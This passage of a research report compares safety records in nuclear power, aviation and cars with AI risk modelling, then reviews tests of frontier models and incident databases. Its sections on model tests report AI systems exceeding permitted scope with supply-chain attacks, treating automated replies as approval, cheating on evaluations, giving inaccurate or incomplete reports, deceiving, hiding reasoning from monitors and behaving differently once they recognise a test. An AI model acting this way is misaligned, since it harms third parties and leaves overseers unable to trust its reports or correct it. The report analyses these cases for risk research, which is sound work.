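American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The study's estimate of one chance in 20,000 per reactor-year implied about a 2 percent chance of a melted core by that date. The stated uncertainty on its accident probabilities was a factor of five in either direction, and at the upper end the chance would have been almost 10 percent. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the estimate was too low for the reactors of the 1970s.

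The study had found that small leaks were more dangerous than engineers had thought, and Three Mile Island was a small leak. But it had not listed a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps, as happened there. The NRC had acknowledged that there was no way to prove that the list of accident sequences was complete.

### Carrying the method over to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why engineers can't simply draw the same trees for an AI system. Engineers can measure and combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system, unlike a valve, may also find a way around a safety rule while pursuing its goal, and so fail in a new way.

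AI systems lack parts with known failure rates, which is a serious handicap when the acceptable risk is tiny. Some aviation standards require a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. To show this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. They can avoid this by combining evidence about separate parts, provided they understand how the parts depend on one another. AI developers, who have only months for testing, rely much more on tests of the whole system.

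Wisakanto and colleagues therefore propose a less exact method. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its connections to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each of these, they imagine the most extreme plausible level while holding everything else fixed, and work out what harm would become possible. They then assign each scenario a broad band for likelihood and severity. The method gives up precision to cover more dangers, on the grounds that rough estimates of the relevant dangers are more useful than an exact estimate that misses them.

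Multiplying uncertain estimates can compound their errors. Suppose an assessor estimates a 20 percent chance that a dangerous capability exists, a 10 percent chance that the system then uses it in a harmful way, and a 5 percent chance that serious damage follows. The combined probability is 0.1 percent. If each estimate could be three times too low, the true figure could be 27 times higher, or 2.7 percent, which is unacceptable for a serious accident. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but experts who share an optimistic outlook will tend to err in the same direction.

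*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looks at dependence between steps. If a model deceives its supervisors, for example, training and monitoring are likely to fail together. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They also complain that published AI risk estimates mostly measure capability. A high score on a hacking test is an input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't measure how often harm will occur or how severe it will be.

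Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that each combines probabilities with fixed requirements. An airliner must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme won't certify a vessel based on a probability, because nobody can verify one. AI developers can't yet guarantee safety in this way, so the researchers want more work on AI systems that engineers can prove are safe. They credit risk modelling with part of the improvement in nuclear and aviation safety, but don't measure how much it contributed.

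The most recent assessment, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), drew on a workshop with 22 experts. It concludes that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor or spacecraft might fail, but that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the standards companies might use instead were written for narrower systems, so those standards offer limited help.

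Rasmussen's team also faced an endless variety of possible failures, but a reactor could release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melted, so they could work backwards from that one event. AI accidents have no single event that they must all pass through. The nearest equivalent is access, since an AI system can do harm only through a network connection, a machine or a person who acts on what it produces. A company that limits these routes can assess the risk far better than one that gives an agent unrestricted access to its computers. But persuasion is a form of access too, and it's hard to list everything that a capable system could persuade people to do.

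For now, these methods can show which barriers matter and where two of them might fail together. They can't provide a trustworthy estimate of the hazard from advanced AI, so they can't show how much it would fall if companies did more safety research.

### Whether complex systems can be made safe

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a gloomier lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

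Perrow also argued that safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a precaution came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

A safety device can make a plant more dangerous if it could interact badly with enough other systems. Suppose a plant has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, and a new device would prevent 30 percent of its accidents, lowering that chance by 0.3 percentage points. Suppose also that possible bad interactions between the device and the plant's other systems add 0.01 points per system. With 20 other systems, they add 0.2 points and the plant is still safer overall, but with 40 they add 0.4 points and the plant is more dangerous.

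A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to contradict Perrow's theory: aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a well-run nuclear plant. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. In an emergency, the person with the most relevant knowledge took charge regardless of rank. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) retells the case of a sailor who admitted to losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted aircraft in flight to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

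Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents with American nuclear weapons. He expected this history to support the Berkeley view, since the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, but he found a long series of near-disasters. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

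Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, but the Berkeley group can also cite this history in support of its view, because no weapon detonated by accident. Both theories are hard to refute because neither predicts how often accidents should happen.

AI developers lack some of the conditions that the Berkeley group thought important. A carrier crew operates equipment that changes slowly, and its routines draw on decades of experience. An AI company may replace its main model several times a year, before staff have learned how the last one fails. Swarms of agents that act within seconds are also complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow would have expected accidents. But an AI company can often stop a system without danger, unlike the operators of a hot reactor.

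### Aviation and nuclear power

Commercial aviation is the strongest evidence that a technology can become far more capable and far safer at the same time. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that a passenger's risk of death was one in 350,000 per flight in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold while aircraft became larger, flew further and much of the flying was automated.

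Exposure also grew, from about 310 million airline passengers in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, or 14 times as many. At these death rates, expected deaths would have fallen from almost 900 a year to about 330. If exposure had grown 100-fold, as the use of a popular AI product can within a few years, deaths would have more than doubled despite the same improvement in safety.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from research, because research, regulation, incident reports and accidents depended on one another. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Engineers had already developed a device that warned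 pilots when they were flying towards the ground, but most airliners didn't carry it.

Research had already produced the device, but most aircraft did not have it until after the crash killed 92 people and regulators required airlines to install it. Regulators also set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which crews could report mistakes with some protection from punishment.

Differences between countries suggest that knowledge is only part of the explanation. Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–2022 the risk of death per flight was more than 30 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest. Airlines everywhere can buy similar aircraft and read the same accident reports, so the gap must come largely from how well countries apply this knowledge through training, maintenance and inspection, all of which cost money.

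Financial pressure seems to affect accident rates too. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones, especially the smaller carriers, tended to have more accidents. This is some of the best evidence from another industry that companies under pressure let safety slip. But it concerns spending on day-to-day operations, so we can learn little from it about research.

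The nuclear record is less encouraging. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) counts accidents that cost at least $20 million. Their rate has fallen since the 1970s to about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, with a sharp drop after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. But Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Someone who only counted accidents would have seen steady progress until Fukushima.

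Worldwide, five reactor cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The 1975 estimate would have implied about one. The comparison is rough because Chernobyl had a very different design and a single tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima, but these are the kinds of surprise the estimate left out.

As in aviation, people in nuclear power often knew about a danger before they acted on it. In 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling too soon. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that this could uncover the core, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study identified a total loss of electric power as an important danger, but according to Bartel, the NRC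 didn't issue a rule on it until 1988.

After Three Mile Island, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share reports of failures. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies knew that another accident at any plant could shut down all of them. This shared risk is the hazard externality in the game models. But American nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so a utility lost few customers by helping a neighbour, whereas AI companies compete directly for the same customers.

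Competition doesn't always make nuclear plants less safe. When American states opened their electricity markets, many reactors passed to owners who had to compete on price. Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that safety suffered, and some measures improved. An unsafe reactor spends more time shut down, so its owner loses money. This suggests that competition is least harmful where safety failures quickly hurt the company responsible. That applies to AI failures that users notice, but not to the danger that a future system might escape control.

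Nobody has long-run data on the share of research that went to safety in either industry, so their records can't show what would have happened if that share had been smaller. They do show that capability can grow without more accidents, and that both industries needed rules and lessons from accidents, as well as research, to become safer.

### Cars and the response of drivers

In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to install seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without these devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman compared actual deaths with a forecast based on the years before the rules and found no reduction. He argued that better-protected drivers drove more dangerously. In his data over time, fewer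 people in cars died, but more pedestrians did.

If AI developers behaved in the same way, safety research would mainly let them move faster. The game models include this possibility but can't establish the size of the effect.

Later research on cars has mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. His result depended heavily on how he forecast deaths without the rules, and other economists who changed the forecast found that the rules had saved lives. Cohen and Einav used data on how many people in each American state wore belts in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws* (2003). They found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government claimed, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks.

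Some devices do seem to change behaviour. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied drivers in Washington State and found that those with airbags and antilock brakes had about as many accidents as expected without them. They concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. A driver can feel antilock brakes working, whereas a collapsible steering column does nothing until a crash.

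*Risky Business*, a review by James Hedlund (2000), suggested that people compensate more for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects them, when they have a reason to take more risk and when they are free to do so. AI developers meet all four conditions. They know which safeguards they have, and they have strong commercial reasons to move faster. They may therefore offset more of a safety gain by moving faster than drivers do on average. But regulators could limit this effect more easily in AI, because a few companies are much easier to watch than 200 million drivers.

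### Whether AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society can handle AI accidents much as it has handled accidents in other industries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital, for example, won't let a system make its decisions until it has worked reliably on less critical tasks, which leaves time to find failures while they are small.

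Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that competition must erode safety. The effect of competition depends on who pays for accidents, which differs between industries. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and grew. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Cruise's owner later closed the robotaxi business. Where companies can push the cost of accidents onto others, Narayanan and Kapoor want each sector's regulators to intervene, as regulators do for food and medicines.

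They find it less alarming that AI companies spend a low share of their effort on safety because, in their view, the people who deploy the systems do much of the work of preventing accidents. They point to ordinary methods such as restricting what a system can access, monitoring it and installing circuit breakers. Aviation's record supports their view, as does the evidence that companies learn to avoid failures that drive customers away.

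Their argument is weaker for accidents that happen before a system reaches customers. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't limit what a developer does with its own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test. AI companies are also handing their own research to AI much faster than hospitals are adopting AI.

The most serious reply is that some accidents might leave nobody able to learn from them. Bostrom wrote in his 2002 paper that people can't deal with threats to human survival by trial and error. Thousands of people died in crashes before aviation became safe, but after each crash investigators could examine the wreckage and engineers could change the next aircraft. After a permanent loss of control over AI, people would not be able to fix the mistake and try again.

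How much this matters depends on how many smaller failures come first. Suppose one AI failure in 1,000 is catastrophic. The chance of getting through the first 100 failures without a catastrophe is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent, so developers would probably have many chances to learn. If one in ten is catastrophic, the chance of getting through the first ten is about 35 percent.

Small failures also have to resemble large ones to serve as warnings. A stuck valve in Ohio could have taught operators about a stuck valve in Pennsylvania because the two reactors worked in similar ways. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would give no such warning, and its good record on small tasks would be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this possibility as speculative. They would also limit any system's power, so that even a deceptive one could do little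 damage. That defence works only if companies keep to the limits as their systems become more useful, and if the limits hold against systems that are better at evading them.

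## Tests on AI models: whether failures grow with capability and shrink with safety work

Most evidence about how AI systems fail comes from tests of whole models, not of their parts. A shortage of safety research matters less if newer models become safer without extra effort, and more if they fail more often or more seriously and safety work reduces those failures.

### What improves with capability

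Researchers usually measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how closely scores on these safety benchmarks follow general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. As a capability score, they used the weighted combination of the 12 results that differed most between models. It captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

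Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

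Ren and colleagues adjusted every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A negative number in the table means more capable models tended to be less safe on that measure.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
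| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Refusing harmful requests disguised by human-written tricks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warn of what they call safetywashing, in which companies could present ordinary capability gains on these benchmarks as safety progress. Several of the benchmarks where scores rose test what a model knows, while those on flattery and power-seeking, where scores fell, test how it tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction for the ethics benchmarks but advise against relying on it without measuring each case.

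A benchmark can also mix the two. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a purer measure had only 0.20. For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score for being right or wrong is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. A model that claims to be 60 percent sure and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that claims to be 99 percent sure and is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.0016 + 0.0475, or about 0.05. Its score is five times better, but it is wrong five times as often as it claims. A hospital that relied on its stated confidence would get a nasty surprise.

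These results partly support sceptics who expect capability research to remove most failures. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and they advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that persist as models grow. But the correlations don't show that capability caused the changes, because the companies also trained their models differently. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how much scores differ, and scores on the power-seeking benchmark, for instance, differed little between models.

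The models of 2024 mostly answered questions, whereas recent ones work for hours with tools. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, examines how such models break rules. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted it as cheating when a model went outside the test's set scope or broke its rules. Another AI model read the records of each attempt and flagged violations, but it could miss some, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

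Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. Capability alone evidently doesn't remove this kind of failure, but it doesn't seem to make it more common either. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was of limited use.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic about the trend. He thinks that, on several measures, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but that they are not improving fast enough for the rising stakes. He considers dishonesty and the exploitation of loopholes unsolved, and thinks models are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his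 intuitions, so his view is expert judgement rather than measurement.

If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the last one, but people give it four times as many tasks and each failure does twice as much damage, expected harm still rises fourfold.

### How often newer models exceed their instructions

In September 2026 AISI reported a test in which the newest of three OpenAI models behaved worst. AISI placed the models in simulated security exercises and checked whether they attacked targets outside the permitted scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

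| Model, oldest first | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Nobody had asked for these attacks, and Astra still occasionally carried them out after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local systems were in scope. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

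AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the 29.2 percent is not an estimate of what customers would see. The test was a simulation and put no real system at risk, but it does show that the newer model did more harm without the filters.

OpenAI's own tests put the two newer models in the opposite order. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* says that Astra, without its usual safeguards, never exceeded its authority in this test, while Sol did so 48 percent of the time.

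OpenAI has a commercial interest in a favourable comparison. The security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement left out the unfavourable independent findings, although OpenAI described them in the accompanying technical document. Both sets of results could still be correct, because they cover different situations. A company can fix a failure it has seen, and a test modelled on that failure will then show a large improvement. AISI itself used information from past incidents to design its tests, and it calls finding new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

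AISI's percentages also combine a model's willingness to attack with its skill. Suppose Sol and Astra both attempted an attack in 30 percent of runs. Sol would then have succeeded in about one attempt in five and Astra in nearly all of them, and the whole difference would come from skill. The actual attempt rates probably differed, since AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. The distinction matters to researchers because training a model to respect limits is a different task from restricting what a skilled model can reach.

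### How much damage a failure could do

AISI measured skill more directly with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

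The models had instructions to break in, so these results don't show whether they would do so unprompted, but they do indicate how serious an unprompted attack could be. If a model went beyond its instructions and attacked a network like this one, it might fail with Sol's abilities but would probably succeed with Astra's.

The test also favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small and had no real users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but its deputy technology chief called them a significant step up.

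Together with the cheating tests, this suggests that the severity of failures is rising more clearly than their frequency. AISI likewise says that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model sometimes carried on with tasks without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

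Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The company had made the model less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. But a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may also try to get around limits on what it is allowed to do. Customers want an agent to find another way when a file is missing, but not when someone has denied it access to the file.

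This case shows that alignment can worsen from one version to the next, even at a company that had just reported an improvement. It also supports part of the sceptic's argument, since OpenAI found the problem before release and kept the model from customers. But the public knows little about the tests behind that decision, and the case can't show how often companies release models with similar problems.

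OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting to users had been one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The further work may have solved much of the problem with authority, but the problem with honest reporting remained.

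### Random errors and consistent ones

How dangerous a failure is also depends on whether a model makes scattered mistakes or keeps pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. If a model picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the variation is variance. Total error is then

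error = bias² + variance

and the share of error that comes from variance is what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence. A value of 0 means that every mistake is consistent, and 1 means that all the error is scatter.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. The same pattern appeared among different attempts at the same question, so it did not arise just because harder questions take longer. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

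Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent errors were. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias (consistent error) faster than variance (inconsistent error), which suggests that they learned the correct goal before they could pursue it reliably.

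Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Random errors could still become less common, because incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance. If a small model has squared bias of 0.20 and variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.02 and 0.08, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent even though variance falls by more than half and total error by three-quarters.

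Random errors are also easier to guard against. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. With four answers, the large model's variance in the example would fall from 0.08 to 0.02, while its squared bias would remain 0.02. Bias is like a shared cause of failure that defeats several barriers in a reactor at once, because asking again doesn't reduce it. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

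The experiment gives limited reassurance about loss of control because its tasks had known right answers and, Hägele and colleagues believe, the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve, so they want more research on badly specified goals. AISI's simulated attacks look more like the result of such a bias. An agent that deceives software developers over many steps to complete an attack is not failing at random, even if it attacks in fewer than a third of runs.

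### Whether more safety work reduces failures

The best direct evidence would come from an experiment in which developers gave otherwise identical models randomly chosen amounts of safety work. No study has done this, so researchers compare models that also differ in other ways.

OpenAI attributes Astra's better results to changes in the training data and in how it graded the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good behaviour. Halving the number of serious flags would be a substantial gain, but OpenAI both designed the changes and ran the test. Astra was also more capable than Sol, so some of the gain might have come from a better understanding of instructions, which capability research would have produced anyway.

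AISI's cheating tests help a little with this problem. Since the cheating rate didn't track capability, AISI infers that it depends strongly on the details of training, including alignment training. This means developers can influence how often models cheat, but it doesn't show how much research that takes. AISI also notes that cheating had been a known problem for more than a year, and that training it away reliably may be difficult.

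AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that the strength of safeguards against misuse depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them and hardly at all on how capable the model is. This is probably the closest that model testing has come to addressing this report's question. However, AISI measured only the weak relationship with capability and inferred the role of effort from differences between companies. Misuse safeguards also have a clearer target than accident prevention, because testers can list the requests that a model should refuse.

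A model can improve on one measure of safety and get worse on another. OpenAI reports that Astra broke security and safety limits less often overall but is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. The evidence on monitoring comes mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade it. A developer could train a model to misbehave half as often and still be no safer if the developer also missed twice as large a share of the remaining misbehaviour.

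Simple comparisons between companies or models could also make safety work look useless even when it helps. Developers add protections when a model worries them, as OpenAI did when Astra reached the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity, so the most heavily protected models may also have the most serious failures. For these reasons, the tests can't show how much a unit of safety research lowers the hazard, which is the number missing from the economic models.

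### Handing safety research to AI

AI systems already do some alignment research work. Transformer reports that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results under human supervision. Anthropic has also built agents that design tests and investigate new models for signs of misalignment, though these agents have many limitations.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks researchers could leave the alignment of superhuman AI to a system that is about as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do it. He considers building such a system much easier than solving the problem themselves. He reports that each generation of models is more aligned than the last, but concedes that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman. Barak doubts that today's alignment is good enough to leave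 the rest to AI. He thinks progress needs many rounds of experiments, which AI can help with, and that developers will keep using AI for riskier work in the meantime.

A more immediate obstacle is that models sometimes cheat and are poor judges of their own work. Transformer describes a study in which language models rated their actions as safer and more correct than they were. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks reinforcement learning encourages this, because a model that points out flaws in its own work may lose reward.

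Even a low rate of undetected cheating could do a lot of damage in a field where most ideas fail. Suppose AI agents test 1,000 ideas for making models safer, and 20 of them work. If the agents produce a false success for 3 percent of the other 980, the company gets about 29 false successes alongside the 20 real ones. Well over half of its apparent discoveries would be worthless, and some might go into the next model. People could repeat every promising experiment, but their time would then limit the pace again. AISI lists safety research among the areas where cheating is especially dangerous, because success there is hard to verify.

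Automated research could therefore increase the amount of safety work much faster than it increases safety knowledge. It would help most with failures that researchers can score reliably, such as an agent exceeding its permissions in a simulated task, and least with finding out whether a model would behave differently once it had the power to resist correction.

### When a model recognises the test

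All these results apply to real use only if models behave there much as they do in tests. OpenAI lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra.

A simple case shows how much it could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r in real use, recognises a fraction a of its tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The tests will then show a rate of

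(1 − a) × r

If r is 10 percent and the model recognises half of its tests, the measured rate is 5 percent. If its successor recognises nine in ten, the measured rate is 1 percent. The developer would see a fivefold improvement, although behaviour in use hadn't changed.

Simulated tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely if it infers that nobody will get hurt. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its supply-chain tests, so the 29.2 percent could be too high or too low as a guide to real use. After reviewing the records and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

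Mowshowitz applies this problem to GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra but had similar scores on most alignment tests. He reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His reading is plausible if recognising a test makes the model behave better. In the simple case above, a measured failure rate of 5 percent implies a rate of 10 percent in real use if the model recognises half of its tests, and 20 percent if it recognises three-quarters.

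## Incidents with deployed and tested systems

If a shortage of safety research causes accidents, accidents should become more likely as capability research gets further ahead of safety research. Investigators should also find that some accidents happened because nobody knew how to prevent them. Reported incidents are rising quickly, but the published counts are weak evidence of how likely accidents are. The few cases with detailed investigations are more useful.

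### What the databases count

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI systems harmed people or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, usually a news report, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022.

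The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to find incidents in news reports in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly total, and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that rate it would find about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the number in the AI Incident Database. The counting method therefore affects the total far more than a year's growth in incidents does.

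The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) also lists hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. By September 2026 it held about 17,000 incidents and hazards, including a bank chief's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. One entry combines OpenAI's Hugging Face attack with a copyright lawsuit. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

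Human editors avoid some of these problems but introduce others. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. Fifteen concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton searched its local news for cases that the foreign press had missed. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The new entries also include a wrongful arrest from 2021.

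Atherton sorted the entries into ten themes. Combining them gives a rough split between misuse and accidents:

| Kind of entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Mostly misuse: scams, political fakes, sexual images, other false or unauthorised media | 76 |
| Mostly accidents: errors in court filings and other formal records, vehicles and robots | 37 |
| Mixed: chatbots and violence or self-harm, agents and cybersecurity, public agencies, pricing and jobs | 35 |

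About half the entries describe misuse, which better accident prevention would do little to stop. Even in the agents and cybersecurity theme, at least 6 of the 11 entries involve someone who set out to attack, defraud or manipulate. In the 108 entries from the previous November to January, Atherton found impersonation for profit to be the largest thread.

### From a count to a rate

A rising count doesn't have to mean that AI is becoming more dangerous to use, because exposure is rising too. OpenAI reported about 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Dividing the incidents by these figures gives a crude rate:

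| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users, late in the year | 300 million | 800 million | +167% |
| Incidents per million weekly users | 0.78 | 0.45 | −42% |

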